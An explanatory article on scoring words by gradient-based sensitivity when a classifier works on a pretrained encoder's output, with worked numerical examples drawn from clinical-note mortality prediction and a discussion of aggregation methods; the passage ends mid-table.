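# Tracing a text classifier's outputs back to words through a pretrained encoder by sensitivity analysis

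## What is being explained, and what does a sensitivity measure?

Sensitivity analysis of a text classifier scores each word by how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in the number that represents the word in the input. This score is the derivative of the output with respect to that number. It is simple to calculate when the classifier works directly on word counts. Many classifiers instead work on a compact vector that a separate, pretrained network has computed from the text. No entry of that vector corresponds to a word, so scoring words requires carrying derivatives back through both the classifier and the pretrained network.

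### From words to a decision in two stages

In *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes* (2018), Sushil, Šuster and colleagues built a system of this type that uses hospital notes to predict, among other things, whether a patient will die in hospital. Its input is a bag of words, a vector that has one entry per vocabulary word and ignores word order. With the vocabulary (fever, stable, cough), the note "fever, cough, fever" becomes (2, 0, 1). The real vocabulary had 71,001 words and the average patient's notes were about 13,000 words long, so most entries for a typical patient are zero.

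Sushil and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights instead of raw counts. A word's TF-IDF weight rises with its count in the document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. A common version multiplies the count by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number containing the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, and a word that occurs in ten gets ln 100, about 4.6, for each occurrence.

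The pretrained network, called an encoder, turns this long vector into a dense representation, typically hundreds of numbers such as (0.31, 0.87, 0.02, …), none of which stands for a word. Sushil and colleagues trained one of their encoders without labels, by setting a random share of the inputs to zero and having the network reconstruct the original vector. One advantage of a dense representation is that "pain" and "ache", which have unrelated entries in a bag of words, can affect it in similar ways. A separate classifier, trained on labelled patients, then takes the dense representation and produces a score for each class.

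A linear classifier that works directly on the bag of words has a weight for each word, so the weight for "fever" can be read directly from the model. When the classifier takes an encoder's output instead, its weights apply to coordinates of the dense representation. A weight of 2.3 on coordinate 17 means that the class score rises with coordinate 17, but which words raise coordinate 17 depends on the encoder.

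The weights are not even a fixed property of the route from words to classes. Let $R$ be the encoder's output and $W$ the weights in the classifier's first layer, so that the layer computes $WR$. Multiply the encoder's output by any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W$ by $WA^{-1}$, and the product is the same for every document:

$$(WA^{-1})(AR) = WR.$$

We can change the coordinates of the encoder's output and adjust the classifier's weights to compensate, without changing the effect of any word. The simplest case is to double coordinate 17 and halve its weights, but a change of this kind can alter every weight in the layer. The classifier's weights alone therefore carry no information about words.

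### Derivatives, logits and probabilities

A partial derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the point (3, 2), the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2 = 12$, so raising $x_1$ from 3 to 3.01 raises $f$ from 18 to about 18.12. The gradient collects all the partial derivatives of one output, here (12, 9). The Jacobian does the same for a function with several outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each input. If the example had a second output, $x_1 + x_2$, the second row would be (1, 1). For an encoder with 71,001 inputs and 300 outputs, the Jacobian has over 21 million entries, and it generally differs from document to document.

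A sensitivity here is the partial derivative of one classifier output with respect to one input feature, evaluated at one document. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes that most deep-learning software computes such derivatives for any layer with a single call.

"One classifier output" is ambiguous, though. A classifier first computes a logit for each class, a score that can be any real number, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual conversion, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so that logits of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Writing $z_k$ for the logits and $p_k$ for the probabilities, the two sensitivities for class $c$ are related by

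$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

A word that raises all the logits equally has a positive sensitivity for a class's logit but zero sensitivity for its probability. The sensitivity for the probability also depends on the classifier's confidence. With two classes and a single logit, the derivative of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times that of the logit, so at a probability of 0.99 it is about a hundredth as large.

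Papers differ on whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits to search for an image that best represents a class, because the search could otherwise raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) differentiates the probability. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), takes the logit as the quantity to explain. The logit is better for asking what counts as evidence for a class, and the probability is better for asking what would shift the balance between classes. Since the two can rank words differently, anyone who publishes a ranking should state which one they differentiated.

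### Sensitivity and contribution

How much would the output move if a feature changed a little? How much did the feature add to the output for this document? People often treat these as one question. A linear model shows that they are two, because there both have exact answers. Let the logit be

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The sensitivity to feature $i$ is $w_i$. Measuring a contribution also requires a baseline, which is a reference input to compare against. For a bag of words, the natural baseline is the empty document, where every entry is zero and the logit is $b$. The difference $z - b$ is the sum of the terms $w_i x_i$, so feature $i$ contributed $w_i x_i$.

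Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) with two investments whose combined value after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if an investor had put in 50,000 and 2,000, the first investment would have produced 52,500 of the final capital and the second only 20,000.

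Suppose a linear classifier of hospital notes gives "hospice" a weight of 4 and "pain" a weight of 0.5, and a note mentions pain twelve times and hospice never. The sensitivities to "hospice" and "pain" are 4 and 0.5, but their contributions (weight times count) are 0 and 6. Ranking the words by sensitivity puts "hospice" first, even though it isn't in the note. This ranking correctly identifies which extra mention would move the prediction most, but it doesn't explain where the prediction came from.

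Sensitivities also depend on units. Dividing a feature by ten and multiplying its weight by ten leaves its contribution unchanged but makes its sensitivity ten times larger. TF-IDF rescales each word's count by its own factor. With the formula above, one more occurrence of a word raises its feature by 4.6 if the word appears in ten of 1,000 documents, but by only 0.69 if it appears in 500. Two words with equal sensitivities can therefore differ almost sevenfold in their effect per occurrence.

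For a model that is not linear, the derivative at the document takes the place of the weight. This gives the score known as gradient × input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line with its slope at $x$, justifies the scores. Extending that line to the empty document gives $f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, so the scores sum to approximately $f(x) - f(0)$. In a linear model the approximation is exact and the score is again $w_i x_i$.

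The scores can add up to much more or less than the change in output. Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) as a running example. Both derivatives are 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the output has risen only from 0 to 1. Each factor is scored for the whole rise because the output would be zero without it. The scores add up correctly when the function is linear, and also in a network of rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) without bias terms, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the function must be linear is therefore slightly too strict. The scores can also miss a feature that mattered if the function has flattened out at the document, because the derivative there is zero. As a remedy, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes integrated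 gradients, which average the derivatives between the baseline and the input.

Papers use "sensitivity" and "saliency" inconsistently, so a method's formula is a safer guide than its name. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recommends "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for what gradient × input measures, because a model can be sensitive to a word position even when the actual word there did not matter. Simonyan and colleagues had already used "saliency" for the gradient alone, as Sarpong and Commey still do.

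### One document or the whole model

A score can also describe either one document or the whole model. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, separates methods that explain a particular decision from methods that describe what a model has learned in general. Researchers often call the first kind local and the second global. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words for sensitivity and contribution, which is a different distinction.) In a linear model, the sensitivity to a word is $w_i$ in every document, so one number is both the local and the global score. Once the model has a nonlinear hidden layer, the derivative depends on the rest of the document, and a word may push the output up in one text and down in another.

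Baehrens and colleagues found a case of this in chemistry, with features much like a bag of words. They described each compound by the counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict which cause mutations, and computed the gradient of the predicted probability at each of 4,512 test compounds. Averaged over the test set, the gradients agreed well with established knowledge. Nine of ten substructures known to promote mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. But the gradients for epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, varied with the type of compound. They were positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained epoxides and just below zero in almost all the steroids. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to the effect, so a single score for epoxides, though right for most compounds,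 would have been wrong for steroids.

### Origins

The method is older than its use on text. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, derives it from perturbation analysis, the study of how a function behaves close to a point, and reviews its uses in the small networks of the 1990s. Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada computed exact derivatives of a network's output with respect to each input and used them to prune (remove) inputs that hardly affected the output. Pruning required one number per input for the whole network, so they combined the derivatives over the training examples with a norm. Other pruning methods differentiated the training error instead. Because the first derivative of the error is close to zero at the end of training, those methods had to compute or approximate second derivatives, which took more computation than the first derivatives that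 were enough for the output. Other groups used output sensitivities to find influential variables in psychiatric data and in the running of a nuclear power plant. Sushil and colleagues present their word scores as an extension of Engelbrecht and Cloete's work from one network to two, using the chain rule to link them.

Baehrens and colleagues objected that input pruning gave only an "ensemble view" and could not explain an individual prediction, so they proposed using the gradient at a single data point. Simonyan and colleagues applied a similar idea to a deep image classifier, ranking pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score. They motivated this with a linear model in which the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance, a definition that captures sensitivity but ignores the pixel's own value. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues,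 2015) brought the technique to sentences, and it describes the decision's sensitivity to a dimension of a word's vector as how much that dimension contributes. One of the paper's own examples shows that the two can differ. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of its three networks had high derivatives only in the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. The words that decided the classification therefore had small derivatives, and Li and colleagues conceded that first derivatives may be only a rough approximation to what each word contributes.

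## How does the chain rule carry a derivative from the output back to a word?

An encoder followed by a classifier is a single function from word values to class scores. Changing one word's value changes the coordinates of the dense representation, and each of those changes affects the score. For each coordinate, the chain rule multiplies the rate at which the coordinate changes with the word's value by the rate at which the score changes with the coordinate, then adds up the products.

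### A sum over hidden units

The symbols from here on follow Sushil and colleagues, so $z_i$ is the value of word $i$ in the document, such as its TF-IDF weight, and no longer a logit. $R_h$ is the output of the encoder's hidden unit $h$, which is coordinate $h$ of the dense representation, and $o_k$ is output $k$ of the classifier. With $H$ hidden units, the sensitivity of output $k$ to word $i$ is

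$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial o_k}{\partial R_h}\,\frac{\partial R_h}{\partial z_i}.$$

In each term, the left factor is the classifier's response to a hidden unit and the right factor is that unit's response to the word. The terms can have opposite signs, so a word that strongly affects several units may still have a sensitivity near zero.

For $K$ classes and $V$ words together, the sum becomes a product of two Jacobians:

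$$\underbrace{J_{\text{pipeline}}}_{K\times V} = \underbrace{J_{\text{classifier}}}_{K\times H}\;\underbrace{J_{\text{encoder}}}_{H\times V}.$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that the chain rule holds if the encoder is differentiable at the document and the classifier is differentiable at the encoder's output for that document. Training the two networks separately doesn't affect this. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, is differentiable everywhere. A rectified linear unit has no derivative at exactly zero, so software usually uses 0 there.

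The matrices $A$ and $A^{-1}$ from the earlier change of coordinates cancel in this product, so the words' sensitivities, unlike the classifier's weights, don't depend on which coordinates the encoder uses.

### An example with three words

Take a vocabulary of three words: "pressor" (a drug that raises blood pressure), "ventilator" and "walking". The encoder has two sigmoid units, and the classifier computes one logit $u$, for death in hospital:

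$$R = \sigma(Wz), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = 3R_1 + 2R_2 - 2.5.$$

Document A contains only "pressor", with value 1, so $z = (1, 0, 0)$ and $Wz = (2, 0)$. The dense representation is $R = (0.881, 0.5)$, the logit is 1.142 and the predicted probability is 0.758.

The slope of a sigmoid unit with output $R_h$ is $R_h(1-R_h)$, which is 0.105 for the first unit and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying the rows of $W$ by these slopes gives the encoder's Jacobian. The classifier's Jacobian is simply (3, 2), and the product is

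$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.210 & 0.105 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.250 & -0.500 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.630 & 0.815 & -1.000 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To get sensitivities for the probability, multiply by $p(1-p) = 0.183$.

| Word | Value in A | Through $R_1$ | Through $R_2$ | Logit sensitivity | Probability sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressor | 1 | 0.630 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.116 |
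| ventilator | 0 | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.149 |
| walking | 0 | 0 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.183 |

A direct calculation confirms the figure for "ventilator": raising its value from 0 to 0.01 raises the logit by 0.0081.

"Pressor" is the only word in the document, yet it has the smallest sensitivity of the three. It has already raised the first unit to 0.881, where the sigmoid is flatter than at 0.5, so adding a little more of it has less effect. The other two words have sensitivities even though they are absent, as "hospice" did in the linear example.

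Sushil and colleagues print this step without the sum. Their equation 3 is

$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial o_k}{\partial R_i} \cdot \frac{\partial R_i}{\partial z_i},$$

where the index $i$ stands for both the word and the hidden unit. Read literally, the equation pairs each word with the hidden unit of the same number. "Ventilator" would then score 0.5 instead of 0.815, and "walking" would have no score because there is no third unit. In the clinical study, whose encoder had 800 hidden units and 71,001 input words, 70,201 words would go without a score. The same formula stands in the earlier workshop paper by Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2017), *Unsupervised patient representations from clinical notes with interpretable classification decisions*, and in the journal version. It is probably a slip in the notation and not in the computation, since the literal formula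 could not have ranked most of the vocabulary, and software that differentiates through both networks does the summing by itself. Anyone who programs the method from the printed equation has to put the sum back.

### One backward pass for all the words

In a deeper network, the chain rule has a term for every path from the word to the output. The classifier that Sushil and colleagues used to predict death in hospital had seven hidden layers of 160 units, and about $2 \times 10^{18}$ paths lead from a single word to a single output. Reverse-mode differentiation sums the terms without listing the paths. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, is a special case of this method. Training uses the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, whereas sensitivity analysis keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives of an output with respect to the input words.

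The procedure has two phases. A forward pass computes the output in the normal way and keeps the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts at the output, where the derivative of $u$ with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the input one layer at a time. For document A, it runs as follows:

1. The derivatives with respect to the hidden units' outputs are the classifier's weights, (3, 2).
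2. Multiplying by the sigmoid slopes, 0.105 and 0.25, gives (0.315, 0.5). These are the derivatives with respect to the units' inputs.
3. Each word collects these two numbers, multiplied by its own weights. "Pressor" gets 2 × 0.315 = 0.630, "ventilator" gets 0.315 + 0.5 = 0.815, and "walking" gets −2 × 0.5 = −1.

The same pass produces the scores for all three words without building the encoder's full Jacobian. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that, in general, one forward and one backward evaluation give the product of a vector and a Jacobian without computing the Jacobian itself. For the clinical encoder, the Jacobian would have 56.8 million entries for each patient, or about 227 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing the Jacobians for all 3,081 test patients would take about 700 gigabytes.

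The saving in arithmetic comes from the order of multiplication. Matrix products give the same answer regardless of grouping, but *The simple essence of automatic differentiation* (2018) points out that the amount of computation can differ greatly. If we start from the output of the seven-layer classifier, every intermediate result is a single row of numbers, and the whole chain takes about 57 million multiplications. If we start from the words, every intermediate result has 71,001 columns, and the chain takes about 20 billion multiplications, or 350 times as many.

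Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that computing the full Jacobian in reverse mode takes, for each output, less than 6 times the work of evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times. Forward mode, which carries derivatives from the input towards the output, takes a similar amount of work for each input instead. Scoring the vocabulary for the 20 diagnostic categories in the clinical study would therefore take 20 backward passes or 71,001 forward ones. Finite differences, which nudge each word's value and rerun the model, also need at least one run per word, and they lose accuracy if the nudge is too large or too small. Baydin and colleagues timed all three methods on a thermodynamic function of 50 variables. Relative to evaluating the function itself, computing the gradient took 1.96 times as long in reverse mode, 7.69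 times as long in forward mode and 28.63 times as long with finite differences.

Reverse mode must store intermediate values, and the memory this takes can grow in proportion to the number of operations. For a network of this kind, it is only a few thousand numbers per document. A bigger concern for text is that the factor of 2 to 3 assumes a forward pass that multiplies every weight. A program that skips the zeros in a bag of words computes the encoder's first layer much faster, so scoring the entire vocabulary may take far longer than making the prediction. If only the words in the document matter, the last backward step can skip all other words.

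When the networks are trained separately, developers often save the dense representations and train the classifier on the saved copies, so differentiation stops at the copies. One remedy is to run the encoder again in the same computation as the classifier, with the encoder's training noise switched off. Another is to compute the classifier's derivatives with respect to $R$ first, then start the encoder's backward pass from that vector instead of from 1. The two networks can even belong to different organisations, because only $H$ numbers per document and class have to pass between them.

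### Linear encoders give each word a fixed weight

Latent semantic analysis is an older encoder for which the chain rule gives an especially simple answer. It starts from a table of word weights with one row per document. A singular value decomposition finds the $H$ directions that account for as much of the table as possible, and the method represents each document by its coordinates along them. Encoding a document then means multiplying by a fixed matrix $E$, so $R = Ez$. With a linear classifier $u = b + \sum_h v_h R_h$ on top, the logit is

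$$u = b + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_h v_h E_{hi}.$$

Together, the encoder and classifier act as a linear classifier on words, with an effective weight $w_i$ for each word. As in any linear model, this weight is the word's exact sensitivity in every document.

Without the sigmoid, the effective weights in the three-word example are (6, 5, −4), so "pressor" has the largest weight in absolute value and "walking" the smallest. The sigmoid's nonlinearity reverses this order for document A.

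Two common additions break the exact result. Some pipelines rescale every dense representation to length 1, which makes each coordinate depend on all the words, so the sensitivities vary between documents. Turning the logits into probabilities also makes the sensitivities vary, although with only two classes the ranking of the words by sensitivity stays the same.

Even in the linear case, the encoder constrains the effective weights that words can receive. A linear classifier trained directly on 71,001 words can set each word's weight independently, but one trained on 300 coordinates can only produce linear combinations of the 300 rows of $E$. Two words with identical columns in $E$ therefore receive the same effective weight, whatever the labels are.

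### How the encoder shapes a ranking

The same constraint applies to nonlinear encoders. For a single layer of sigmoid units, the sensitivity can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_i} = \sum_h a_h W_{hi}, \qquad a_h = \frac{\partial u}{\partial R_h}\,R_h(1-R_h).$$

The vector $a$ depends on the document and the task, but it is the same for every word. In document A it is (0.315, 0.5). Words differ only in their columns of encoder weights, which were fixed by training before the classifier existed. Two words with identical columns have identical sensitivities in every document, for every class and task. If their columns differ by a vector $\delta$, their sensitivities differ by $a \cdot \delta$, which cannot exceed the length of $a$ times the length of $\delta$.

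Suppose the vocabulary also contained "pressors", with encoder weights (1.9, 0.1), compared with (2, 0) for "pressor". Its sensitivity in document A would be 0.648, close to the 0.630 for "pressor". If the same encoder were used for a different task, with the logit $4R_2 - R_1$, the sensitivities would be −0.21 for "pressor" and −0.10 for "pressors", still close together compared with 0.90 for "ventilator" and −2.00 for "walking".

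An encoder that gives similar weights to words that occur in the same documents will give the whole group high sensitivities, even if only one of the words predicted the outcome in the labelled data. A word that never occurred in the labelled documents can also rank near the top if it was in the encoder's training text. Its score correctly describes how the model would respond to the word, but is weak evidence that the word itself is associated with the outcome. Sushil and colleagues found "pressor" and "pressors" among the same ten top words, but the classifier need not have learned about each one separately.

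The length of a word's column also matters, because a word with large encoder weights can have large sensitivities for many unrelated tasks. A simple check is to rank the words by column length alone and compare the result with the task's ranking. However, the encoder alone does not determine the ranking. With 800 units, the classifier can use many different directions, and in the clinical study the top words of different tasks hardly overlapped.

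The effect remains when the encoder has more layers. The backward pass still reaches the first layer with one vector $a$ shared by all the words, and the last step still multiplies $a$ by each word's column. The deeper layers change only how $a$ is computed. In encoders that read tokens in order, the corresponding last step involves each token's embedding vector.

### Encoders that find their output by optimisation

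The chain rule needs a derivative for every step, and some encoders do not compute their output with a differentiable formula. One is doc2vec, the other encoder in the clinical study, which learns a vector for each word and each document so that a document's vector predicts its words. For a new document, it holds the word vectors fixed and adjusts the document's vector until the predictions stop improving. Sushil and colleagues say their sensitivity method can be transferred to doc2vec but leave this to future work.

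The obstacle is that $R$ is the solution of a minimisation problem. In the version of doc2vec that ignores word order, each occurrence of word $i$ adds a loss $\ell_i(R)$, which is large if the vector $R$ predicts the word poorly. With $z_i$ now the word's count, the encoder looks for the $R$ that minimises

$$L(R, z) = \sum_i z_i\,\ell_i(R).$$

Implicit differentiation gives the derivative of the solution without a formula for the solution itself. At a minimum, $\partial L/\partial R = 0$. This has to remain true as $z$ changes, so the total derivative of the left side with respect to $z$ is also zero. Solving for the derivative of $R$ gives the formula in *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (2020):

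$$\frac{dR}{dz} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial R^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z\,\partial R}.$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum, and a flatter minimum moves further when the document changes. In the right-hand matrix, the column for word $i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$, which describes how one more occurrence of the word would pull $R$.

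A case with a known solution illustrates the formula. Let $R$ be a single number and let $\ell_i(R) = (R - c_i)^2/2$, with $c = 0$ for one word and $c = 1$ for another. The count-weighted sum of these losses is smallest when $R$ is the average of the $c$ values, weighted by the counts. With counts of 1 and 3, $R$ is 0.75 and the second derivative is 4, so the derivative of $R$ with respect to the second word's count is $-(0.75 - 1)/4 = 0.0625$. One extra occurrence of that word would move $R$ to 0.8, a change of only 0.05, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes and the effect per occurrence shrinks as the count grows.

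We can score every word without computing the full matrix $dR/dz$ by solving one linear system, Hessian × $a$ = $g$, where $g$ contains the classifier's derivatives with respect to $R$. The sensitivity to word $i$ is then $-a \cdot \nabla\ell_i(R)$, with the same vector $a$ for every word. If the loss comes from a softmax over the vocabulary, this equals $a \cdot (q_i - \bar q)$, where $q_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $\bar q$ is the average word vector under the model's predictions. Words with similar vectors therefore have similar sensitivities in doc2vec as well.

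*Flexible Differentiable Optimization via Model Transformations* (2022) states the conditions for this formula in its account of the implicit function theorem. For doc2vec, the gradient of the loss must be continuously differentiable near the solution and exactly zero there, and the Hessian must be invertible. The softmax loss is smooth enough to meet the first condition, but the other two can fail. For a very short document, the loss may keep falling as $R$ grows without limit, so it has no minimum. Adding a small penalty on the length of $R$ makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The loss then has exactly one minimum and the Hessian is invertible, but the scores describe the penalised encoder rather than the original.

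The requirement of a zero gradient is harder to meet in practice. Many implementations stop after a fixed number of passes over the document. They also approximate the loss with a few randomly drawn words at each step, so the function they minimise keeps changing. For approximate solutions, *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) instead recommends differentiating through the steps of the algorithm that produced them. This treats every update of $R$ as another layer, with the random draws held fixed. It takes more computation, but it gives the derivative of the vector that the classifier actually received.

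*Optimistix* (2024) presents a library that offers both routes and uses the implicit formula by default. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes a tool that only needs the user to write, in Python, the conditions that a solution must satisfy.

### Classifiers without useful derivatives

The chain can also break after the encoder. Sushil and colleagues built on an autoencoder for patient records by Miotto and colleagues, who passed its dense representations to random forests. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares coordinates of the representation with thresholds. A tiny change in a coordinate usually crosses no threshold, so the output stays the same and the derivative is zero. At a threshold, the output jumps and has no derivative. The chain rule therefore gives every word a score of zero for almost every document.

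A single tree on top of the three-word encoder might output 1 if $R_1 > 0.7$ and 0 otherwise. For document A, $R_1$ is 0.881, so the output is 1. All three sensitivities are zero, although deleting "pressor" would lower $R_1$ to 0.5 and the output to 0.

One way around this is to train a differentiable classifier to imitate the forest and explain the imitation, but the scores are then only as good as the agreement between the two classifiers. Another is to delete or change words and rerun the whole pipeline, which works with any classifier but takes a run for every change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes a faster alternative, DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards instead of derivatives. It compares the document with a baseline and splits the change in each model's output among that model's inputs. For trees, the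 split uses Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time.

To link the two models, let $\psi_h$ be the part of the classifier's change that belongs to unit $h$, and let $\phi_{hi}$ be the part of unit $h$'s change that belongs to word $i$. The contribution of word $i$ is

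$$\psi_i = \sum_h \phi_{hi}\,\frac{\psi_h}{R_h - R_h^{\text{base}}}.$$

This has the same form as the chain rule, but the fraction is the average slope from the baseline to the input rather than the slope at a point. If a unit has the same value for the baseline and the input, the method sets the fraction to zero. With the empty document as the baseline, the single tree's output rises from 0 to 1 and $R_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.881, so the fraction for the first unit is 1/0.381. "Pressor" accounts for the whole rise of 0.381 in $R_1$, so its contribution is 1. If the contributions within each model add up to the change in that model's output, the word contributions add up to the change in the final output.

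Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a neural network that extracted features from images of handwritten digits and passed them to boosted trees, a classifier built from decision trees. They removed the 10 percent of pixels with the highest positive or negative scores and measured how much the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, two methods that treat the pipeline as a black box, and about as well as a third, IME. It also ran at least ten times faster than any of them. The result supports using DeepSHAP on an encoder followed by trees, but digit images are much easier than long documents with tens of thousands of possible words.

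DeepSHAP's scores measure contributions relative to a baseline, not sensitivities as the chain rule does. DeepSHAP may also give different scores to two pipelines that compute the same function in different ways, whereas the derivative depends only on the function. For that reason, Chen and colleagues suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads to investigate, but prefer methods with stronger guarantees, or interpretable models, for high-stakes decisions.

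## How are sensitivities from many documents combined into one score per word?

To rank words for a whole dataset, we have to combine the sensitivities from all its documents into one significance score per word. Sushil and colleagues do this in two steps. For each of the classifier's $K$ outputs, they take the root mean square of a word's sensitivities over the $N$ documents, and then they keep the largest of the $K$ results:

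$$S_{ki} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial o_k^{(j)}}{\partial z_i^{(j)}}\right)^2}, \qquad \phi_i = \max_{k}\, S_{ki}.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a high score means that some output responds strongly to the word, without indicating the direction.

A second document in the three-word example illustrates this. Document B contains "ventilator" and "walking", each with value 1, so $z = (0, 1, 1)$ and $Wz = (1, -1)$. The dense representation is (0.731, 0.269) and the logit is 0.231. Both hidden units have a slope of 0.197, which gives logit sensitivities of 1.180, 0.983 and −0.786.

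| Word | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressor | 0.630 | 1.180 | 0.905 | 0.275 | 0.946 |
| ventilator | 0.815 | 0.983 | 0.899 | 0.084 | 0.903 |
| walking | −1.000 | −0.786 | −0.893 | 0.107 | 0.900 |

The combined order is the reverse of the order in document A. "Pressor" ranks first because of document B, which doesn't contain the word. In B, the first hidden unit is on a steeper part of the sigmoid than in A, so the word's sensitivity is almost twice as high.

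### From pruning to explanation

The formula comes from a method of pruning inputs by output sensitivity, which Engelbrecht credits to Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete. He names three norms for combining an input's sensitivities over the training set: the sum of the absolute values, the Euclidean norm and the maximum. He chooses the root mean square over the examples, which is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of examples, and the maximum over the outputs.

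One of Engelbrecht's tests used a time series with ten inputs, only three of which affected the result. After training, the seven irrelevant inputs had scores between 0.07 and 0.23, and the three relevant ones had scores between 0.59 and 1.12. Because no irrelevant input scored zero, Engelbrecht had to look for a gap in the ordered list, and he concedes that how large a gap to look for depends on the problem. A list of 71,001 words may have no such gap.

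Taking the maximum over outputs makes sense for pruning, because an input is safe to remove only if no output depends on it. The drawback for explanation is that the final score doesn't show which class the word affects.

### When the maximum over classes matters

With two softmax outputs, the maximum changes nothing. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so any change in one is matched by an opposite change in the other:

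$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{\partial p_2}{\partial z_i}.$$

In document A, "ventilator" has a sensitivity of 0.149 for the probability of death and −0.149 for the probability of survival. The squares of the two sensitivities are equal in every document, so the word has the same root mean square for both classes.

With two separate logits, a word that raises both equally can reach the top of the list without affecting the prediction. Taking the derivative of the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

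With many classes, the maximum over probabilities tends to give higher scores to words for classes that the model often considers likely. Suppose a word raises the logit of one class at a rate of 1 and does not change the others. Its sensitivity for that class's probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 if the class has a probability of 0.3 but only about 0.02 if it has a probability of 0.02. Words that matter for a rare diagnosis can therefore rank low, even if they are highly specific to it. Ranking words separately for each class avoids this but makes the report longer.

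Other ways of combining the outputs can rank the words very differently. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes an R package that averages the square roots of a word's scores for the separate outputs and squares the result. Suppose a network has 20 outputs, and one word scores 1 for one output and 0 for the others, while a second word scores 0.05 for all of them. Under the maximum, the first word's score is 20 times the second's. Under the NeuralSens rule, the first word scores 0.0025 and the second 0.05, so the second word's score is 20 times the first's. The package also averages the signed mean sensitivities over the outputs. For softmax probabilities, that average is zero for every word, because the sensitivities of all the classes sum to zero in every document.

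The choice between logit and probability also affects how much each document counts, because squaring the sensitivity for a probability also squares its factor of $p(1-p)$. With two classes, a document at $p = 0.5$ has over 600 times the weight of one at $p = 0.99$, so a ranking by probability mostly reflects the documents on which the classifier is undecided. In the example, the root mean squares for the probability are 0.221, 0.201 and 0.189. The order is the same as for the logit, but the gaps are wider because document B, with a probability of 0.558, counts more than document A.

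### Cancellation and rare but strong effects

Root mean square is one way to combine a word's sensitivities across documents. Two made-up words show how it differs from the alternatives. The first has a sensitivity of +0.8 in half of the documents and −0.8 in the rest. The second has a sensitivity of 8 in 1 percent of the documents and 0 in the rest.

| Word | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Maximum absolute value |
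|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 or −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 in 1 percent | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |

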